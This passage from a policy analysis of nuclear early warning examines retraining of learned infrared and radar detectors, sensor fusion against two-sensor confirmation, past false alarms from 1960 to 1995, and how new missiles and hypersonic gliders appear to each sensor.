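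A rough calculation favours the defenders too. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack with the new missile is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that a missed confirmation does as much harm as a false one. Under the both-must-agree rule, retraining one stale detector would cut the miss rate from 30.7 to about 2 percent, which would prevent one missed confirmation in about 3,500 years. If the retrained software caused extra false confirmations more often than that, the update would do more harm than good. If a false confirmation were 100 times as harmful as a missed one, the limit would be one extra false confirmation in 350,000 years, a rate no test could verify.

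This calculation treats the chance of attack as fixed, but it may not be. Falcone and colleagues point out that the threat to launch under attack deters an adversary only if the adversary believes the United States would detect a first strike. If a rival learned that American detectors missed its new missile, a surprise attack might look more attractive. The benefit of retraining would then include deterring some attacks.

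The United States still has the option to launch under attack, which makes minutes of warning valuable. The Department of Defense keeps its land-based missiles on daily alert, and Falcone and colleagues argue that having this option at all pushes a president towards haste. The policy may change. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly in the Trump Administration’s* (2026), the Pentagon is conducting a nuclear strategy review in place of a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, who leads the review, reportedly wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an adversary's nuclear weapons as possible. A force with that task has more use for its silo missiles than one that only has to retaliate, so losing silos after a missed warning would matter less if the Pentagon relaxed the requirement.

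Launching missiles is only one use of a warning. Hayes quotes Strategic Command's instruction that warning must support "force survival" as well as "force employment". According to War on the Rocks, a surprise strike would probably destroy bombers on the ground and fixed command posts, among other targets. With a few minutes' notice, crews could get some bombers into the air and aides could move the president. They could reverse both steps if the alarm proved false, although an adversary who saw the bombers take off might be alarmed. For these steps, a miss can do more harm than a false alarm, so officers have reason to act on one sensor. In the early minutes they would have to, because the missile is still below the radars' horizon and only the infrared detector can pick it up.

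The survival of American forces also weakens the defenders' case. If enough weapons survive for a president to wait out a real attack, a president can also wait out a false alarm. Falcone and colleagues propose a policy called "decide under attack", in which the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if no warheads arrived. That policy would make a missed confirmation less harmful, but it would also make a false one much less likely to start a war. Survivable forces therefore don't by themselves justify accepting more misses to avoid false alarms.

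## The case for merging both sensors into one learned judgement

The arguments for slow and for frequent retraining both assume that officers compare separate verdicts from infrared and radar. Under a third proposal, a form of sensor fusion, engineers would train one model on data from both sensors, and officers would receive a single estimate of how likely an attack is.

The main advantage of merging the sensors is that it could reduce missed attacks. A fused model can use a signal that falls below a single detector's threshold, whereas separate detectors would discard that signal before their verdicts are compared.

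### Where the data can meet

Engineers can merge the sensors at three stages, which *Decision Level Fusion* (2018) calls the data level, the feature level and the decision level. *Decision Level Fusion* tests its method on pairs of sensors, including a radar paired with an optical sensor.

At the data level, software matches the satellite's brightness readings with the radar's echoes from the same object. One model then classifies the object from the combined measurements.

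When sensors are merged at the feature level, each sensor's software reduces its measurements to a short description. The infrared description might include the plume's brightness, burn time and heading, while the radar description might include the object's speed, path and echo strength. A model then takes both descriptions as one input and produces one judgement.

In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a further step combines the detectors' conclusions. That step can be a simple rule, such as requiring both to agree, or a formula that gives more weight to the more reliable detector. Dual phenomenology is close to decision-level fusion, but officers combine the conclusions.

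Some research on self-driving cars, which combine cameras with radar, compares the three levels of fusion. *A Method for Target Detection Based on Mmw Radar and Vision Fusion* (2024) describes decision-level fusion as easy to build but less accurate, and feature-level fusion as a compromise. A review, *MmWave Radar and Vision Fusion for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), says that data-level fusion loses the least information and feature-level fusion gives the best detection. It adds that decision-level fusion needs a model of how the sensors' outputs vary together, which is difficult to build, and the same difficulty applies to nuclear warning.

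A car's camera and radar view the same road at the same moment, but a warning satellite loses most of its signal some minutes before a radar can detect the warheads. Software has to project the infrared track across that gap and decide which radar object it belongs to. *On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014) examines a similar problem in ballistic missile defence (BMD), where engineers have to match tracks from a ship's or ground radar with those from an interceptor's infrared seeker. The software must confirm that two tracks belong to the same object before combining them, and the missile may by then be in several pieces. If the satellites misjudged the speed of a warhead travelling at 7 kilometres a second by 1 percent, its predicted position would be about 17 kilometres off after four minutes. If the software then matched the wrong tracks, the model would combine one object's plume with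 a different object's radar echo.

Data-level fusion also depends on agencies sharing their raw data. Devin Elder of Northrop Grumman told a conference in March 2026 that some don't want to, possibly because of classification, according to ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026).

### Two weak signals

Suppose the software processes 20 harmless events for each missile, and each detector reports a missile only when it calculates a probability of at least 90 percent. A new missile produces a faint plume. A missile is 20 times as likely as a harmless event to produce this infrared reading, which makes the odds even, so the infrared detector calculates a probability of 50 percent and reports nothing. The radar echo is weak too, and a missile is again 20 times as likely as a harmless event to produce it, so the radar detector also calculates 50 percent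 and reports nothing.

A model with both readings can multiply the evidence:

odds of a missile = (1/20) × 20 × 20 = 20 to 1

This is a probability of about 95 percent, so the fused model reports the missile. A rule that requires reports from both detectors would have missed it, as would a rule that requires only one, because neither detector had reported anything. Engineers could lower each detector's threshold to 50 percent, but both would then report many more harmless events.

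The multiplication is valid only if the two readings are independent once the object is known. If some harmless source tended to produce both readings, the radar reading might add only a factor of two, and the correct odds would be 2 to 1. A model that had not learned this link would still multiply by 20 and give a false alarm with 95 percent confidence.

Two separate detectors could achieve this gain without a single learned model if they reported the strength of their evidence instead of a yes or no, and a formula combined the numbers. But data-level and feature-level models can also use the relation between the readings. For known missiles, for example, burn length is related to warhead speed, and a model with both measurements can check whether they fit.

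### Chinese research on fused verdicts

China has built large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it has the equipment for two-sensor confirmation. Richter and Tom argue that Chinese experts have prioritized merging the sensors. They connect this with a preference for speed, and mention a Rocket Force research director who was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and leave more time to decide.

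The studies they describe include one by people associated with the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang, who tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by combining several sensors. Two others, by authors affiliated with the Chinese military, used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output.

Li, Zhou and colleagues describe one of these models in *Temporal-Spatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (2017). They built a neural network that uses fuzzy logic, in which an object can belong to a category to some degree. It merges features from several sensors into one result, merges that result with the next moment's, and repeats this until the result passes a threshold. They report that it coped well with noise in their experiments. The decision depends on a single combined number,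 so it doesn't require a second sensor to agree.

Three of the same researchers, Li, Zhou and Lin, had earlier studied sensors that disagree. In their 2015 conference paper, *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition*, they simulated five sensors that had to distinguish a warhead from a decoy or some other object. In one example, four sensors favoured a warhead, while the fifth gave a warhead no support.

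| | Warhead | Decoy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four agreeing sensors | 0.50–0.55 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.30–0.35 |
| The dissenting sensor | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Result by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Result by simple averaging | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Result by the authors' method | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Dempster's rule is a standard way of combining uncertain evidence. It multiplies the sensors' support for each possibility, so if one sensor gives a warhead zero support, the combined result rules a warhead out. Li and colleagues treat this as a paradox to correct. Their method uses stored expert knowledge to revise the conflicting reading, and in this example it raised that sensor's support for a warhead from zero to 0.75. They reason that an enemy may have deceived or jammed the sensor. This is sensible in missile defence, their paper's subject, where the worst result of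 overruling a sensor may be a wasted interceptor. In nuclear warning, overruling a sensor may remove the evidence that would have prevented a false alarm.

*Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System*, another Chinese simulation, also weights each result partly by how well it agrees with the others, which suppresses isolated results. These papers show what researchers have proposed and tested, mostly on invented or simulated data, but they don't show what software the Chinese military uses in its warning centres.

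### An American request for fusion software

The United States has also shown interest in fusion. In its September 2026 call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) complained about outdated threat models and also asked for AI software that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. The software would have to display data within five seconds of receiving them, with a goal of two. It would give operators visual displays and alerts with confidence scores, and send results to other machines through interfaces that could drive automated command-and-control workflows.

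DIU was seeking prototypes, with proposals due on 24 September, so this is not a fielded system. Based on official documents and other public sources, Saltini and colleagues do expect AI-driven fusion to enter American strategic warning, where it would reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. They say central processing hubs currently correlate satellite detections with radar tracks, which doesn't require one learned model for both sensors.

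Faster software would not bring radar data any sooner. Two minutes after an ICBM launch from central Russia, a fused model would have only infrared data on that missile, however high its confidence score. If the display labelled the score as fused, officers might mistake it for two-sensor confirmation at least six minutes before the northern radars could supply any data.

### Losing the second verdict

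Richter and Tom warn that fused verdicts can make it harder to tell which sensor supports an alarm, and two-sensor confirmation depends on knowing that. A fused score of 95 percent might come from two moderate signals, or from a very strong infrared signal and almost nothing on radar.

DIU asks for "data provenance", a record of where the data behind an output came from. It could show that radar data entered the model, but not whether the radar data alone would have supported an attack report. Engineers could test this by rerunning the model without the infrared data, if they had trained it to work with one sensor missing. But the second run would use the same trained parameters, so it could repeat a mistake from the first.

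One training error can corrupt a fused model's whole judgement. If engineers mislabel some falling rocket stages as missiles, a separate radar detector might classify similar objects as missiles, but the infrared detector would still detect no plume. A fused model trained on the same examples could learn to classify a radar track without a plume as a missile.

A gap in the training data can cause a miss in much the same way. If every missile in the archive has a fairly long burn, a fused model may learn that a fast warhead always follows a long burn. If a new missile has a faster-burning engine, the infrared detector might accept its plume and the radar detector might accept its track, but the fused model might reject the pair as a mismatch.

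A fused model's false-alarm rate is also harder to verify. To establish the illustrative error rate of 1 in 1,000 for a single detector, testers would need about 3,000 harmless events without an error, or about two weeks' worth for infrared. To show that a fused model matches the 1 in a million of two independent detectors, they would need about 3 million events, or 38 years' worth. The separate tests are much shorter because they don't prove that the detectors err independently. The sensors' different physics gives some reason to expect independence, but testers have no similar basis for shortening the test of a fused model.

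Examples that include data from both sensors are even scarcer. The short-range rockets that infrared satellites record in a regional war never rise into view of the northern radars. To train a fused model on those launches, engineers would have to simulate the radar data.

### Fusion as advice

Supporters of fusion can reply that officers can keep the separate verdicts. One detector would use only infrared data, another only radar data, and a fused model would run beside them. Only the two separate verdicts could confirm an attack, but officers would look more closely if the fused score were high. In the example with two weak signals, they would have a fused estimate of 95 percent but no confirmation, which might justify reversible steps such as getting bombers into the air.

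Richter and Tom would count a similar arrangement as a sign that China requires two-sensor confirmation. They look for "dual algorithms", separate AI assessments that each receive data from one type of sensor. Officers could then trace each verdict to its sensor, although separately trained models can still make the same mistakes. Other signs would be evidence that fused outputs serve only as advice or support, and more discussion among Chinese leaders of false alarms. Richter and Tom find few of these signs in Chinese journals and public discussion.

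This evidence is indirect. Richter and Tom judge that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards, but they add that secrecy makes this difficult to assess with high confidence and that research on fusion doesn't prove the safeguards are absent. Chinese researchers have also worked on single-sensor software. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Infrared Ballistic Space Target*, Liu, Lü and colleagues (2010) used a neural network to classify objects above the atmosphere from simulated infrared data alone. Neither their paper nor the fusion papers establish whether Chinese warning centres keep a separate infrared verdict. A Chinese analyst who had read only the American request for fusion software could wrongly conclude that the United States was abandoning two-sensor confirmation.

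Keeping fusion advisory may also be difficult. Richter and Tom warn that operators short of time may rely on a confident fused verdict instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. A rule that only the separate verdicts count would prevent this only if officers still followed it when the screen showed a fused score of 95 percent.

### One model to recertify

With full fusion, engineers have only one model to retrain and recertify, but a change affecting either sensor can make that model out of date. Suppose that over some period infrared needs two updates and radar needs one. Engineers would retrain three times whether the detectors were separate or fused. With separate detectors they would test only the retrained one each time, but with a fused model they would have to test its judgement of both kinds of data, because new parameters can change how it treats the sensor that needed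 no update. They could save work by combining the updates, but the model would then stay out of date for longer.

DIU wants software with components that engineers can upgrade independently, and it favours suppliers who can automate retraining. Independent upgrades are easiest when each sensor has its own detector. In feature-level fusion, a new infrared component that represented plumes differently would change the input to the shared model, so engineers would have to retest and perhaps retrain that model. Automated retraining could produce new versions faster than they could be approved in trials.

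If the fused model's output is used only as advice, engineers have three models to maintain instead of one or two. Since the fused model cannot confirm an attack, they could update it more freely and keep the stricter approval process for the two detectors.

With full fusion, officers have no independent estimate to consult while the model is out of date. In the earlier example of a radar report without an infrared one, trusting an outdated infrared detector made a 23 percent chance of a real missile look like 1 percent. With separate detectors, officers would still have the radar's estimate of 50 percent and could ask whether the infrared detector was out of date. A fused model with the same gap in its training would give them only the 1 percent estimate.

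## What past false alarms show about the second sensor

The argument for slow retraining assumes that when one sensor reports an attack that isn't happening, the other will contradict it in time. Five well-known false alarms test that assumption, three in the American warning system and two in the Soviet and later Russian one. In all five, officers had to make a judgement before a second kind of sensor had clearly corrected the first, though the reasons differ.

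| Alarm | What went wrong | What another source showed | How long the doubt lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | An American radar mistook the Moon for missiles | No infrared satellites were in service | A short time | The radar system predicted no points of impact |
| November 1979 | Test data entered NORAD's live computers | The sensors showed no attack | Six to eight minutes | Officers checked the sensor data |
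| June 1980 | A chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages | The sensors showed no attack | Some minutes | Officers checked the sensor data and compared displays |
| September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported American missiles | Radars could not yet have seen them | Some minutes | A duty officer judged the report false, and no missiles came |
| January 1995 | Russian radar crews suspected that a research rocket was a missile | The rocket was real | Several minutes | Its path led away from Russia |

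### False signals in one sensor

On 5 October 1960, echoes from the Moon set off a missile alarm at the new warning radar in Thule, Greenland. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. Its software probably matched the echo to one of those later pulses and so calculated far too short a distance. But the system predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

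Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings, says officers quickly understood the mistake. Whichever account is right, the officers had no second kind of sensor to consult. Six months later, DDRE (1961), the Pentagon's research directorate, still described the radar network as partly operational and the planned warning satellites as under development. Officers rejected the alarm because the radar's own data did not fit an attack.

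That check failed on 3 October 1979 because the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported both a launch and a point of impact for a falling rocket body. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, later described a false report of a launch off Oregon, probably this one, as "chilling". In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The infrared satellites should have detected no engine burn, but Hart and Goldwater don't record what the satellites showed.

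A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast leaves very little time to wait for a second sensor. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) estimated how long a president would have to decide after waiting for both sensors. The estimate was 13.5 to 20.5 minutes for an ICBM attack, but 2.5 minutes at best for a submarine attack, and no time at all if the second detection came late.

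In September 1983, Soviet infrared satellites falsely reported first one missile and then several more leaving the United States, probably because sunlight was reflecting off high cloud. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles on that path. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with so few missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system.

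The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably overstates Petrov's role when it claims that only his doubt stopped a Soviet launch. His job was to report his judgement up the chain of command, and he had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had some minutes in which radar could contradict the satellites, though nobody knows whether they would have waited. The case fits the theory of two-sensor confirmation well, but Petrov had to decide before the radars could help him.

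### A thousand conferences, six of them serious

Most false signals never became widely known. Marsh obtained NORAD's counts of the conferences its officers held from 1977 to 1983. The routine conferences dealt with events such as known test launches and changes to the sensors.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
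| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six second-level threat assessment conferences, or about one for every 167. They never held a third-level missile attack conference, which brings in the president. The number of possible threats grew almost sixfold, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

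These figures are the best evidence that the warning process as a whole rejects false signals, but they don't show how often the second sensor was the reason. NORAD's commander ended a conference when all the available data indicated either a threat or no threat. For a Soviet test missile, the satellite's estimate of its heading might have been enough to rule out an attack without radar.

Marsh also writes that no false alarms occurred after 1980, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped", though its definition may have been wider than hers. She says that in the earlier false alarms the sensor sites had seen no launch, but at Mount Hebo the sensor itself produced the false report.

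### Faults in the computers behind the sensors

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive. It also appeared at SAC headquarters and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the warning did not look like a local glitch because all four places showed it. But the false data all came from NORAD's computer system, so four matching screens were no better evidence of an attack than one.

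The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced the alarm to test data that someone had accidentally fed into the live warning computers. Nobody established exactly how the data reached the displays, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. The system contained 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

Officers resolved the alarm by checking the sensor data. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which says satellite data failed to confirm any missiles, and eight minutes according to the National Security Archive. NORAD officers later said they had seen "a very high probability" of error almost from the start. Even so, at least ten fighters took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

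The National Security Archive quotes a more alarming account by Robert Gates, a former White House official who later led the CIA. Gates writes that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980.

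The November alarm partly supports those who want fewer software changes, because it began with a software test on a live warning system. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. This let NORAD test changes more safely without having to make fewer of them.

The next false alarm, which had a simpler cause, began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of a launch, but SAC sent bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

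Investigators blamed a chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The fault returned on 6 June, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. The secretary of defense later told President Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests.

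According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the June report because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Only the lack of sensor detections would also have exposed the November alarm, which came from a test scenario. The scenario was meant to resemble an attack, and it appeared at all four command posts.

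To check the sensors, officers also needed a connection that did not pass through the faulty equipment. The satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts, but the northern radars that watched for ICBMs sent theirs only to NORAD. SAC could therefore check a false warning of a submarine attack against both satellites and radars. For a false warning of an ICBM attack, it could check the satellites itself but had to rely on NORAD for the radar. If a fused model replaced these separate feeds, officers would lose the means they used to resolve both alarms.

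SAC changed its duty officer's orders in response. Previously, he was to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting them. NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and installed a display showing what it was sending to the other command posts.

These faults were rare but disproportionately serious. NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, though it kept no records of this before June 1980. That would make three to five cases between January 1979 and June 1980. In the same 18 months officers held 147 conferences on possibly threatening detections. Yet two of the four threat assessment conferences in that period came from computer or communications faults and only two from sensor detections.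 (GAO lists the alarm of 6 June as a fifth, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, says that officers contained it below that level.)

The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. When a sensor produces a false signal, operators at its ground station and analysts at NORAD can reject it before senior officers hear of it. A fault in the equipment that sends out NORAD's conclusions occurs after these checks.

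It also undermines the most reassuring estimate in Marsh's thesis. She took the six threat assessment conferences as a rate of one false alarm a year and assumed that false alarms occur at random and independently. For two to overlap by at least three minutes during a 30-minute ICBM flight, the second must begin within 27 minutes of the first:

P(overlap) = 27 / 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 0.005 percent

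At one false alarm a year, that would happen about once in 19,467 years. Marsh considered even this too pessimistic, because her rate includes pairs of alarms from the same kind of sensor. But at least two of the six alarms came from shared equipment, where one fault could in principle create false reports from both kinds of sensor. If 1 false alarm in 100 appeared on both, officers would see a false confirmation about once a century. The fault might be an error in a message, as in 1980, or a gap in the data used to train both detectors.

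### Real rockets that were not attacks

In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected missiles in flight. Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for training. For one of them, the warning system calculated a "threat fan", the area where a missile might land given its direction and path so far. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called a threat assessment conference.

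A second sensor reporting the same missile would have been correct, but its agreement would not have shown officers where the missile was going. The sensor could have helped only by measuring the path more precisely, which would have narrowed the range of possible destinations. A rule that requires both sensors to agree makes no use of that extra precision if it checks only whether each has detected a missile.

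Russia faced a similar problem on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Russian radar crews saw a multistage rocket rising from a direction in which they expected American submarines to fire. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, and Russian officers tracked the rocket for several minutes before they could tell that it was flying away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a launch decision.

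Russia's satellites mainly watched the American missile fields, so they were poorly placed to check this launch. But a satellite with a clear view would have detected a real engine burning. Suppose that, from the radar track alone, officers thought an attacking missile, a research rocket and a false echo were equally likely. An infrared report would have ruled out the false echo and raised the chance of an attack from one third to one half. More sensors reporting the same burn would have left the chance at one half, because missiles and research rockets both have engines.

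Officers needed evidence that would distinguish a missile from a research rocket. The rocket's path did so after a few minutes, and the Norwegian notice would have done so before the launch. A detector that could identify the type of rocket might also have helped, but only if it had learned what such a rocket looks like, and this one was larger than those scientists had usually launched from that site. An unfamiliar object can therefore cause a false alarm as well as a miss, and when the object is real, a second sensor cannot be relied on to correct the false alarm.

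### Missed attacks and learned detectors

None of the detectors in these cases was a learned model. Engineers could replace a chip or move software tests to another building, and then show that they had removed that source of error. But a trained model can be wrong about a missile even when every component works as designed. The old alarms are therefore no basis for estimating how often two such models would be wrong together.

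Past false alarms also provide almost no evidence about misses. No country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so there is no missed attack to study. The closest substitute would be foreign test launches that the sensors failed to report, but NORAD's conference counts exclude these because officers hold a conference only after receiving a report of a possible threat.

In 1979 and 1980, officers' screens showed missiles that neither satellites nor radars had detected, supposedly 1,400 of them in November 1979. The officers were right to treat the lack of detections as decisive. A lack of detections from an outdated detector deserves less weight, but experience would encourage officers to treat it the same way. Someone who dismissed every alarm described here without checking a second sensor would have been right each time, but would also have dismissed a real attack.

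Hart and Goldwater saw part of this problem in 1980. They praised the officers who had rejected the June alarms, but asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. They noted an "air of confusion" after officers had concluded that the data were wrong, and questioned whether checklists and training could prepare anyone for a sequence of events nobody had foreseen.

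## How new missile types look to infrared satellites and to radar

A second sensor makes up for an outdated detector only if the new missile still resembles known missiles on that sensor. A new booster mainly causes errors in the infrared detector, and decoys mainly cause errors in the radar detector, so in both cases the other sensor can help. Other new weapons are harder to confirm. Satellites easily detect the launch of a hypersonic glider, but radar detects it late. An orbital weapon may look harmless on both sensors, and both may miss a low-flying cruise missile.

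A sensor and its software can fail against a missile in three ways. The missile is unseen if the sensor registers no usable signal from it, and unrecognised if the detector discards or mislabels the signal. It is misjudged if the detector correctly reports a rocket or an object in space, but the software classifies it as harmless or predicts the wrong target.

Retraining helps a detector recognise a new type of missile once engineers have good examples of its signals, but it doesn't help with missiles the sensors can't pick up. If the detector mistakes a missile for something harmless, retraining can correct the error only if the two differ in the sensor data.

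### A new booster on a familiar path

Russia's Sarmat, a heavy liquid-fuelled ICBM, is a current example of a new booster. Sputnik's *Straight Out of the Silo* (2026), a Russian state-media report, describes a successful test on 12 May 2026 and a plan to put the first regiment on duty by the end of that year.

Infrared satellites would detect Sarmat's very bright plume, but the way its brightness changes as the engines burn and the stages separate may be new. An outdated detector might label the missile as an older type or as a space rocket, and a learned filter might discard the detection. The launch site makes the worst of these mistakes less likely, because a large rocket rising from a known silo field is suspicious whatever its type. Sarmat may also resemble the Soviet-built Voyevoda, another heavy liquid-fuelled missile, which American satellites have had decades to record.

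Once the engines stop, the type of booster hardly matters. The warheads coast on an ordinary ballistic path, and the northern radars pick them up after about the usual eight to ten minutes. Unless Russia has also changed the warheads, the radar detector will be classifying a familiar object. The two detectors would therefore seldom fail together, and retraining the infrared detector would solve most of the problem.

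Engineers have few Sarmat flights on which to train a detector. UNN's *Russia may have secretly tested the "Sarmat" nuclear missile* reports an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation. Only two successful tests are reliably known. Activity at a silo suggests a third in autumn 2026, but the published images show no direct sign of a launch. In November, *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (Murdoch, 2026) reported that the same institute saw signs that the missile was being prepared for combat duty.

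The American satellites probably recorded the May flight, since the Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had notified the United States in advance, according to *Rosyjskie wojsko przeprowadziło test nowego strategicznego pocisku balistycznego* on the Polish news site Dziennik.pl. Even if a detector recognised both successful flights, its true miss rate for Sarmat could still be as high as 78 percent at 95 percent confidence. Failed launches would add some data if the engines burned for a while.

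Sputnik quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that the Sarmat missile can fly a suborbital path as well as a ballistic one, and that its range may exceed 35,000 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a longer range is useful only for taking an indirect route. If Sarmat could take such a route, the northern radars might be in the wrong place to confirm the launch, however well their software recognised its warheads.

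### How height limits radar warning

Radio waves bend slightly downwards in the lower atmosphere, so a radar's view extends a little beyond the visible horizon. Engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius, R, as one third larger than it is. For an object at height h, the line of sight is then approximately:

d = √(2 × 4/3 × R × h)

With d in kilometres and h in metres, this becomes d = 4.12 × √h. An object 50 kilometres up comes into view about 920 kilometres away, and one 1,000 kilometres up comes into view about 4,100 kilometres away. The second object is twenty times as high but comes into view only about 4.5 times as far away, because distance grows with the square root of height.

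We can convert distance into warning time by assuming that the radar is next to the target and the object flies straight towards it at a constant height and speed.

| Object | Height | Line of sight | Speed over the ground | Time from radar contact to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic warhead near the top of its arc | 1,000 km | 4,120 km | 5.6 km/s | 12 minutes |
| Weapon in low orbit | 200 km | 1,840 km | 7.6 km/s | 4 minutes |
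| Glider early in its glide | 50 km | 920 km | 6 km/s | 2.6 minutes |
| Glider late in its glide | 37 km | 790 km | 3.5 km/s | 3.8 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 100 m | 41 km | 0.26 km/s | 2.6 minutes |

By this estimate, a radar at the target gets over nine minutes more warning of a ballistic warhead than of a fast glider. It gets slightly more warning of the slower glider than of the faster one, even though the slower glider flies lower and comes into view closer to the target.

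The formula is least accurate at great heights. It leaves out a term that is small for aircraft but large for objects in space, and it includes bending of radio waves at heights where there is almost no air. If we use plain geometry and ignore bending, the distance along the ground is about 3,400 kilometres for an object at a height of 1,000 kilometres and 800 kilometres for one at 50 kilometres. Warning time is then about 10 minutes for the ballistic warhead and 2.2 minutes for the glider, so the difference is still nearly eight minutes.

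Other errors matter more for low objects. If a radar's lowest beam points 3 degrees above the horizontal, a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometres first enters it about 580 kilometres away, which leaves 1.6 minutes. For a cruise missile, raising the radar antenna 25 metres above flat ground would extend the line of sight from 41 to 62 kilometres, though hills could shorten it again. An object above the horizon may also return too weak an echo to detect, and the software needs several echoes to form a track.

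Most American warning radars are well forward of the likely targets, which leaves more time for the whole warning process than the table suggests. But a lower altitude also reduces the area each radar covers. For objects at 50 kilometres, that area is only about one eighteenth of what it is for objects at 1,000 kilometres. If Strategic Command calculates its coverage colours for ballistic missiles, a network could be rated green and still have large gaps against gliders.

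### A glider with a familiar launch

A hypersonic boost-glide weapon starts on a large rocket, as an ICBM does. The glider then separates, re-enters the upper atmosphere and flies on without power, using lift to stay up and turn. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated such a flight with data from an experimental American glider. The simulated glider began its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at a height of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres a second.

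The infrared detector would probably recognise a glider's launch, because the rocket is similar or identical to one that carries ordinary warheads. Radar confirmation would take longer than for a ballistic warhead. A glider would come into view of a radar directly under its path, 5,000 kilometres from the launch site, after about 13 minutes, compared with eight to ten for a ballistic warhead. If the glider passed more than about 900 kilometres to one side, that radar would not detect it, and officers would have to wait for a radar nearer the target to do so.

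Tracy and Wright found that air resistance slows gliders so much that a ballistic missile on a flattened path reaches a distant target sooner. The flattened path also keeps the missile lower than a normal arc would, so radar detects it later. Radar confirmation can therefore come late with old missiles too.

#### How bright a glider is

After the rocket burns out, a satellite can still detect the glider if its surface is hot enough. Tracy and Wright calculated that existing satellites could follow it for most of the glide. Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, recalculated the heat using a detailed airflow simulation and found that the glider would be much fainter. The results below are for a glider travelling at 6 kilometres a second and are given in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction.

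| | Narrow band of the retired Defense Support Program satellites | Wider band assumed for SBIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Tracy and Wright | 43 | About 370 |
| Candler and Leyva, at the same height | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva, at a corrected height of 57 km | 2.95 | 22.1 |
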